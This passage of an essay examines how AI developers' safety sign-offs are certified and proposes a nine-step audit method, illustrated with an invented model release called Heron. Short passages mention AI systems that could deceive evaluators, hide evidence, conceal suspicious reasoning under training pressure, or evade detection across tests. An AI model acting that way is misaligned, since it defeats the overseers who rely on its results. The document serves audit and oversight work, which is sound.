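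Securities law covers part of the gap. The chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, already certifies its quarterly reports. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic has issued a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Once its shares are listed, its officers will have to certify its reports too. Their disclosure controls and procedures would then have to inform them of any safety incident that investors should know about. But the certification concerns what the company tells investors, so an officer could truthfully certify a report that disclosed a reckless release.

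### A formula for relying on experts

When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, settles a privacy or data security case, the order often includes a standard clause requiring a senior officer to certify every year that the company is complying with it. The certification must rest on the officer's personal knowledge or on the knowledge of subject-matter experts the officer reasonably relies on.

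The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook is the best-known example. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for misleading users about their privacy. The order required Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its designated compliance officers to certify separately every quarter that its privacy program met the order's requirements. Once a year they had to certify compliance with the whole order. The FTC warned that a false certification would expose them to personal civil and criminal penalties.

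Because a chief executive can't inspect every database, the FTC's clause explicitly lets officers rely on other people, provided that those people are experts and the reliance is reasonable. Officers know these conditions from the start. Section 302 leaves them to work out how far they may trust their managers, and the SEC judged Stumpf's trust unreasonable only after the fact. The FTC's clause doesn't require the experts to sign anything, but an officer who may later have to defend relying on them has good reason to get their statements in writing.

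For an AI model, the clause would let a chief executive rely on tests by the company's biologists when certifying that the model can't give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. This reliance would be reasonable if the biologists had tested the version the company was about to release, had enough time, and had raised no doubts that remained unresolved. An executive who knew that the biologists had asked for another month could not reasonably rely on their tests.

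The Facebook order has limits as a model for AI. It concerns a standing program that officers recertify every quarter, so an error in March can be found in June. A launch happens once, and a certification three months later would come too late for anyone harmed in between. The order also followed years of alleged violations at a single company. Extending it to every developer would require a new law, or an agreement like the accord but more detailed.

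### No common measure

A division controller and her auditor can disagree about the $1.9 million invoice, but both apply the same accounting rules to it. No comparable rules exist for assessing a model's dangerous abilities. Boise State Public Radio quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that there are no standards even for how embedded evaluators should work.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, as a common measure. It would be used with other evaluations to set shared limits on how capable models may become before their developers must prove that their safeguards are adequate. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, InfoCom reports. The measure also misses improvements that come from having a model reason in steps. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal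 code, and outsiders can't verify them. Specialists at two companies could therefore both sign truthfully that their models were below the same limit, even if one model was far more capable.

Without a common measure, more depends on the signer's judgment. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Accounts contain judgments too, such as how much of a disputed invoice a customer will pay, but the company can later compare that estimate with what the customer paid. A judgment that a model couldn't have done something dangerous may never get such a test.

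### A model that changes until launch

The stock at the Ohio plant on June 30 is a fixed quantity, even if someone counts it badly. A model's behavior, however, can change after the first safety tests because developers keep adjusting the model. Suppose a specialist finishes her tests on Monday and signs on Tuesday. On Wednesday engineers retrain the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, and on Friday the company releases it. Her certification is still accurate for the version she tested, but customers will use the retrained version.

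A model's known abilities can also grow when nobody has altered it. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more abilities. For models subject to the EU's rules, it promises to update its safety report if further training materially changes what the model can do, if new uses materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether its most capable models need such an update. Anthropic allows up to 30 days between the date its Risk Report covers and publication. In October, the plant accountants' signatures were nearly three weeks old when the manufacturer asked whether anything had changed, and a model can change much more than a stock of valves in that time.

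### Few people who can check

Three people signed the stock figure. Even if two of them relied on the first, an auditor who doubts the plant accountant in Georgia can send almost any qualified accountant to the warehouse. Far fewer people can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen, because that takes knowledge of both laboratory work and AI testing. One specialist may therefore design a test, run it, interpret the results and advise on the release. She may be the only person who understands the test, even if a dozen others approve the release after reading her summary.

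Outside reviewers are also scarce. Anthropic notes that no well-established organizations review reports like its Risk Reports. It requires reviewers to have significant experience with dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships there. Each condition is sensible, but few candidates meet all three.

### A deadline the company sets itself

A public company must file its quarterly report by a legal deadline, but an AI developer chooses its own launch date and can postpone it, so a sub-certifier can ask for two more weeks without asking the company to break the law. The pressure comes from competitors instead. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing and that the tests then went ahead without appropriate security checks. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI,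 alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the newspaper's account or the state's claims.

Competition is also part of the formal rules. In one scenario, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead over its rivals. A specialist at such a company may find that her conclusion about the model counts for less once a competitor catches up, whereas a controller can decide what to do about her company's stock figure without considering whether another company's is worse.

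### Signing for what an AI system reports

Developers increasingly use AI systems to write test questions, grade the answers and summarize the results. A manager who signs for those results may be vouching for work that no person did in full. Accountants also rely on software, but an inventory system that adds incorrectly makes the same mistake every time, so someone can find the fault by checking a few sums.

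Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems are capable enough, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being able to deceive people and hide evidence. At that stage, it recommends very high standards of proof, including careful study of whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. One of OpenAI's higher risk levels covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations. A clean result from such a model could mean that it is harmless or that the test missed the danger.

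A shared AI tool can also be a common source of error. If one system grades the tests for biology, cyberattacks and deception, a fault in it may affect all three sign-offs, even if a different specialist signs each one.

Rereading a small sample of the answers is likely to miss rare grading errors. Suppose an AI system grades 2,000 answers and wrongly passes ten dangerous ones. A specialist who rereads 50 answers chosen at random has only about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the ten. To have a 95% chance, she would have to reread about 520. A form that records only "test results reviewed" would not show how many she reread.

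## How to audit the sign-offs behind an AI release

An auditor of an AI release needs to check whether the company obtained the sign-offs its own rules require, and whether the evidence supports what the signers claimed. Both checks are necessary because a company may complete every form after poor testing, or test well but forget to request a required approval.

No published standard covers this kind of audit. The closest guide, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), describes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the second level, auditors spend months on the company. They repeat a sample of its tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff from several departments. The nine steps below organize this kind of work around the signatures. The order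 of the steps, the map of claims, the grading of signers and the search through drafts are new and untested proposals.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions.

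The audit team needs people who understand AI tests and people who know how to check compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares six kinds of reviewer and finds none strong in both. It rates AI evaluation firms high on AI expertise and low on compliance reviews, and the big accounting firms the opposite, so it suggests combining the two.

This section uses an invented release as its example. A developer launches a model called Heron on Thursday, October 15, 2026. Fourteen people have signed for 62 claims, and the chief executive approved the launch based on their signatures. The audit begins in November.

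### Step 1: Map every signer, claim and layer

The auditor asks for the signed forms, the approval system's records and the release procedure in force on launch day, then decides what to count as one claim. "Testing was complete and the safeguards are adequate" makes two claims, because the tests could be complete and the safeguards still too weak. A good rule is to keep splitting until a single piece of evidence could prove each claim false.

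Heron's map has ten specialists at the bottom, four heads of department above them, and the chief executive at the top:

| Signers | Number of claims | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | 9 | The evaluation report, which she wrote |
| Biology, cyberattack and deception specialists | 15 | The evaluation report |
| Filter engineer and monitoring lead | 10 | The evaluation report and some logs of their own |
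| Heads of safety and product, general counsel | 9 | A two-page summary of the evaluation report |
| Security, privacy, incident-response and compliance specialists | 15 | Their own logs and records |
| Head of security | 4 | The security specialist's statement |

The auditor then compares the map with the company's release procedure and all its public statements about the model's safety, looking for claims that nobody signed. For example, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model may advance to its next stage, so an auditor there could expect a record of each review and ask who vouched for it.

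At Heron's developer, nobody signed a statement that customers would get the same model and safeguards the company had tested. The evaluation lead vouched for the tests, the head of product vouched for the launch, and each assumed the other had covered the period between testing and launch.

Some claims are too vague to test. *Third-party compliance reviews* warns that reviews of vague commitments can turn into box-ticking, and notes that a reviewer may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine. If a signer certifies only that "appropriate monitoring is in place", the auditor should ask them what the monitors cover and write down the answer before testing it.

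### Step 2: Trace each claim to its evidence

For each claim, the auditor requests the document, log or data the signer used, in the version the signer saw. The auditor should trace this evidence back to raw records, such as test outputs, because a summary contains only what someone concluded from them.

A person can sincerely sign off on an answer that changes when someone asks for the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR, an evaluator, had Anthropic confirm a checklist of assumptions about two of Anthropic's models. One assumption concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further,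 found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The evidence may also be too imprecise to support the claim. Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have distinguished a 2% chance from a 45% chance.

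The auditor also marks on the map which signatures share a source. Nine of Heron's 14 signatures rely on the evaluation report, so the auditor counts them as one piece of evidence about the tests and examines the report once in depth.

AI tools can help match claims with files, but the auditor should open the files too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident. With 62 claims, an auditor can read the evidence and judge it personally.

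### Step 3: Compare the tested version with the released one

In this step, the auditor compares the model identifier in the test logs with the one in the system that serves customers. The identifier can be a hash, a short code that software computes from the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If the two hashes match, the company tested the weights that it released.

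An auditor needs to check more than whether the weights match. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to anything around the model, such as its standing instructions, tools and the filters that block dangerous requests. A small change to any of these can make misuse much easier without changing the hash of the weights.

The best record is a list that the company signed before testing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such a list for public agencies that use AI to judge grant applications. The agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software, and stores it in a public log so it can't quietly change the rules later. A developer could keep a similar list for each release and add the filter settings.

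Without such records, an auditor who can only query the finished product is in a weak position. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software-based method that lets users reliably detect a substituted model if the provider is determined to hide it. For instance, a provider can send only some requests to a different model, which makes statistical tests much less sensitive. According to the paper, the most robust remedy is special hardware that certifies which code and weights it runs.

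The auditor has to choose which differences between versions matter. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on services that sell AI coding agents, argues that checks against a single reference version either accuse honest providers who made authorized changes or miss models derived from the one the provider claims to offer. It makes the authorized variants part of the claim. Before comparing any variants, an auditor can likewise ask the company which ones it had authorized.

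Heron's weights match the tested version, but its filter has changed. The filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and during the tests it blocked everything above 30. On October 12 a product engineer raised the limit to 50 because the filter was blocking students' requests for help with chemistry homework. The company calls the change minor, but the auditor leaves the matter open because no signer vouched for the new setting.

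### Step 4: Put evidence, signatures and launch on one timeline

Dates typed on forms are easy to get wrong, so the auditor asks for the time stamps from the test system, the approval system and the launch.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mon, Sept 21 – Fri, Oct 2 | The evaluation team tests the model. |
| Mon, Oct 5 | The evaluation lead finishes her report. |
| Wed, Oct 7 – Fri, Oct 9 | Nine specialists sign. The compliance specialist approves by email. |
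| Mon, Oct 12 | The product engineer loosens the filter. |
| Tue, Oct 13 | The head of security signs in the morning. The other three heads sign within four minutes of each other in the evening. |
| Wed, Oct 14 | The chief executive approves the release. |
| Thu, Oct 15 | Heron launches. |
| Fri, Oct 16 | The approval system records the compliance specialist's form. |

The choice here is which later events should reopen a signature, and age alone is a poor guide. A ten-day-old test is still good evidence if the weights haven't changed, but a three-day-old test of a filter is out of date if someone adjusted the filter yesterday. All the specialists signed before the October 12 change. The four heads signed after it, but three of them relied on a summary that described the old setting.

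Outside reviewers already tie their opinions to dated versions. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote another review for the version it received on March 3. It promised a further update if changes in the public text materially affected its opinion. Signers could do the same by stating on the form which version they vouch for.

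### Step 5: Judge each signer

The auditor should ask whether each signer could have recognized an error, had seen the evidence and was free to refuse. To answer these questions, the auditor should request records of the signer's qualifications, who opened which file, the terms of bonuses, and the later careers of people who objected to earlier releases. The auditor can then decide how much weight each signature deserves, and a rough grade of "strong", "some" or "little" is precise enough.

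METR's advice on Anthropic's staff survey also applies to sign-offs. METR recommended describing what access respondents had to the model and for how long. It was especially skeptical of estimates of what a model could do at its best when they came from people who had spent little time with it. Someone who signs for a model's limits after using it for an hour may not have found out what it can do.

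Heron's biology specialist gets a "strong" because she helped design the tests, read the whole report, and once delayed a release without harm to her career. The head of product gets "little" for his claims about safety, because he read only the summary and part of his bonus depends on the launch date. He may still be right about safety, and his signature counts for more on his claims about customer support.

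Almost all signers at AI developers have a financial interest. *Third-party compliance reviews* cites research in which groups with a shared reward were more likely to act dishonestly, and notes that a launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. If all 14 signers own shares, the auditor can't solve the problem by trusting some signers over others, and needs more evidence that doesn't depend on any signer's word.

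### Step 6: Follow every exception, draft and replaced signer

For each exception, the auditor has to decide whether the company fixed the problem, convinced the signer or overruled the signer. This requires the edit history of every form, the messages sent with it, and a list of everyone the company asked to sign, including those who didn't.

In Anthropic's survey, five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the statement was inaccurate.

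METR also warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result toward low risk, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. An auditor could test for this bias by asking the same follow-up questions of a few people who signed without raising concerns.

The file should also record any outside assessor's refusal to give an assessment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the organization examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and "declined to provide any formal assessment". An assessor may decline because it lacks time or because the evidence is worrying, so the auditor should ask for the reason and find out whether the people approving the release had heard it.

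Drafts can contain doubts that were removed from the final document, but a shorter list of problems may also mean that some were addressed. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points between the two versions.

Heron's file contains one exception, in which the cyberattack specialist wrote that the longest hacking tasks had run out of time before the model could finish. The evaluation lead repeated them over the weekend with twice the time, the model still failed, and the specialist withdrew her exception in writing. The test logs confirm that the problem was repaired.

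One draft is more troubling. On October 7 the biology specialist wrote that the safeguards were adequate "with the filter set at 30". The form she signed the next day lacked those words because someone in the head of safety's office had shortened all the statements to fit a template. The signed form shows no condition, but she had never meant to vouch for a filter set at 50.

The auditor also finds that a different privacy specialist signed for the previous model. She moved to another company in September. When the auditor calls her, she says she had no objection to Heron.

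### Step 7: Repeat a sample of the checks

In reperformance, an auditor repeats a check that the company says it carried out. The auditor asks for the test questions, software, grading rules and original outputs, and needs access to the released version of the model. Checking the original record may be enough for a claim about staffing or access rights, but a claim about the model's behavior usually requires running the test again.

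Repeating all 62 checks would take too long, so the auditor has to choose how many to repeat and how to pick them. Suppose that seven of the claims are unsupported and the auditor draws 21 at random. The other 41 stay outside the sample. The chance that the first unsupported claim is among those 41 is 41 in 62. If it is, the chance for the next is 40 in 61, and so on. The chance that the sample misses all seven is therefore

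(41 × 40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) ÷ (62 × 61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 4.6%

With a sample of 20 the chance would be 5.5%, so 21 is the smallest number that brings it below 5%. The same sample is much less likely to catch a smaller number of unsupported claims:

| Unsupported claims among the 62 | Chance that a random sample of 21 misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 12% |
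| 7 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% |

The calculation is simpler for a very large set of claims, such as all those a developer's staff signed over several years. If 10% are unsupported, each sampled claim has a 90% chance of being supported, and a sample of n misses every unsupported claim with probability 0.9ⁿ. That probability is 5.2% for 28 claims and 4.7% for 29, so the auditor needs to check 29 for 95% confidence of finding at least one unsupported claim. This is only eight more checks than Heron's 62 claims require, even if the set contains thousands.

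Unlike the calculation for clean signatures, this one doesn't require the claims or their signers to be independent. The randomness comes from the draw, so the calculation holds even if all the faults stem from one report. But the auditor must make the draw from a list that the company can no longer change. The result also depends on the auditor recognizing every unsupported claim in the sample. If repeating the checks exposes only four out of five unsupported claims, the chance of missing all seven rises from 4.6% to about 10%.

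More elaborate sampling designs, such as one that draws more heavily from the dangerous areas, need different formulas. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), which US government auditors use, advises consulting a sampling specialist when a procedure involves complex statistics.

A repeated test that finds nothing may be broken. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), a study of how AI models process sequences, accepts a clean result only if the same test, on the same loaded copy of the model, also detects a fault that the researchers planted. Without this check, the study would have cleared three models that had not loaded properly. According to its evaluation report, Heron failed all 40 tasks in building hacking tools. Before accepting another zero when repeating the test, the auditor gives Heron some easier tasks that it is known to solve. If Heron fails those too, the setup is faulty.

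All 21 claims in Heron's random sample are supported. The auditor could now report that the sign-offs were complete and that fewer than seven claims were likely to be unsupported.

The auditor also picks some claims because earlier steps cast doubt on them. One is the filter engineer's claim that the filter blocks at least 95% of dangerous biology requests, the company's minimum. The evaluation report puts the rate at 97%. The auditor tests the filter on 200 such requests. At the old setting it blocks 193, or 96.5%, but at the released setting it blocks only 166, or 83%. Allowing for chance, the true rate at the released setting is probably between 77% and 88%, far below the minimum.

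This finding changes the verdict. Two other claims depend on the same figure: the biology specialist's claim that the safeguards are adequate and the head of safety's claim that they meet the company's standard. None of the three claims was in the random sample, which had a 28% chance of missing them all. The finding shows that three people vouched for a protection that customers' requests did not have to pass through, but it does not show that anyone has misused Heron.

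*The Mask Is Not the Model* also raises an objection to this step. It reports that some models could not be loaded on ordinary hardware, and concludes that the company releasing a model is often better placed than outsiders to certify it. But the auditor would then have to audit the company's certificate too. The auditor can instead run the tests on the company's machines, ideally in what Brundage and colleagues call a secure evaluation environment, where the company can neither watch nor influence them.

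A successful repetition confirms only that the test gives the result the company reported. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as saying that it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. The auditor should therefore ask the signers why they think each test resembles real use.

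### Step 8: Interview signers apart from their superiors

The auditor asks for a staff directory and chooses names from it instead of accepting a suggested list. METR tried something similar in 2025. After Anthropic had completed the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is too few to settle much.

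OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. The company limits which employees Apollo Research can interview and in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, including the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during work with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now say less to an auditor.

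*Third-party compliance reviews* recommends that interviews be private and credibly anonymous, and that management clearly explain what confidentiality agreements allow. Because there are only 14 signers, a remark about the filter would soon reveal who made it. The auditor can reduce this risk by interviewing all 14 and several people who signed nothing, and by reporting only answers that another record confirms.

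If there isn't time for everyone, the auditor must choose whom to see first. The forms themselves offer some warning signs, though each of them can have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | What may have gone wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several forms have identical wording | Signers copied a text without thinking about it | The legal department requires a standard text | Drafts, and whether signers can restate the claim in their own words |
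| Several people sign within minutes | Nobody read the evidence | They had just discussed it in a long meeting | Minutes, and the log of who opened the report |
| No exceptions over many releases | Signers are afraid or inattentive | The company repairs problems before it asks for signatures | Repairs made shortly before signing, and known errors that signers missed |
| Signatures are dated after launch | The company launched without approval and completed the file later | Someone approved in time, and the system recorded it late | Emails and time stamps from before the launch |
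| A signer can't explain the claim | The signature was a formality | The signer is nervous, or properly relied on a named expert | The expert, and what the signer asked before relying on that person |

At Heron's developer, three heads signed within four minutes because they had just come out of an hour's meeting about the release. But the log shows that none of them ever opened the full report, and in the interview the head of safety can't say which filter setting the 97% figure refers to. The compliance specialist's late signature is harmless, since her email of October 9 shows that she approved in time.

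An auditor learns the most by asking signers to show what they did. The auditor asks the biology specialist to open the files she used and say what result would have made her refuse to sign. She says she would have refused if the filter had blocked less than 95%, and that she learned of the new setting only after the launch. The product engineer who loosened the filter was not a signer. He says nobody told him a safety approval depended on the old setting.

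### Step 9: Word the conclusion

The auditor has to choose what to vouch for, and should write separately about the approvals and the claims. The records for this step are the auditor's own notes, which should let another auditor follow each sentence back to its evidence. A conclusion about the approvals might read:

> The company's procedure required 14 people to approve the October 15, 2026 release of Heron. All 14 approved it before launch. One did so by email, and the system recorded her form the day after launch. This paragraph does not address whether the claims they signed are supported.

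Had the filter passed the test, the auditor could have added:

> We traced all 62 claims to their evidence and repeated the checks behind 21 of them, chosen at random. All 21 claims held for the released version. If seven or more of the 62 claims had been unsupported, our sample would have had at most a 4.6% chance of missing them all. Nine signers relied mainly on one report, so we do not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

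After the finding on the filter, the paragraph about the approvals can stay as it is. The one about the claims has to change:

> The evidence does not support three claims about safeguards against biological misuse. The company tested its filter at one setting and released it at another. At the release setting, the filter blocked 83% of the dangerous requests we sent, below the company's minimum of 95%. Of the other 59 claims, we repeated the checks behind 21, chosen at random, and found them supported. We traced the remaining 38 to their evidence without repeating the checks.

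A company's claim can also be true when its evidence doesn't adequately support it. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but judged that Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. An auditor who agrees with a claim but finds the evidence inadequate should say both, because a company told only that the auditor agrees has no reason to improve its next survey.

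If a company withholds a record, the auditor's conclusion should name the record. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If Heron's developer had refused to hand over the filter's change history, the auditor could not have concluded that the claims about the filter were supported. The conclusion should also disclose any power the company had over the text. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's 2026 review, which was part of a pilot, but made no redactions.

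Brundage and colleagues also caution against judging a whole company by its best-known product, since a developer may run other versions with weaker safeguards internally or for particular customers. The conclusion about Heron should therefore apply only to the weights and settings that customers received on October 15.

Companies often repair a fault before the auditor publishes. In that situation, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research, one of the original text and one that accounted for the expected corrections, with an appendix on the differences. If Heron's developer sets the filter back to 30 in late November, the auditor can test it and issue a dated update. The original finding should stay on the record, because the filter was too loose for the first six weeks after launch.
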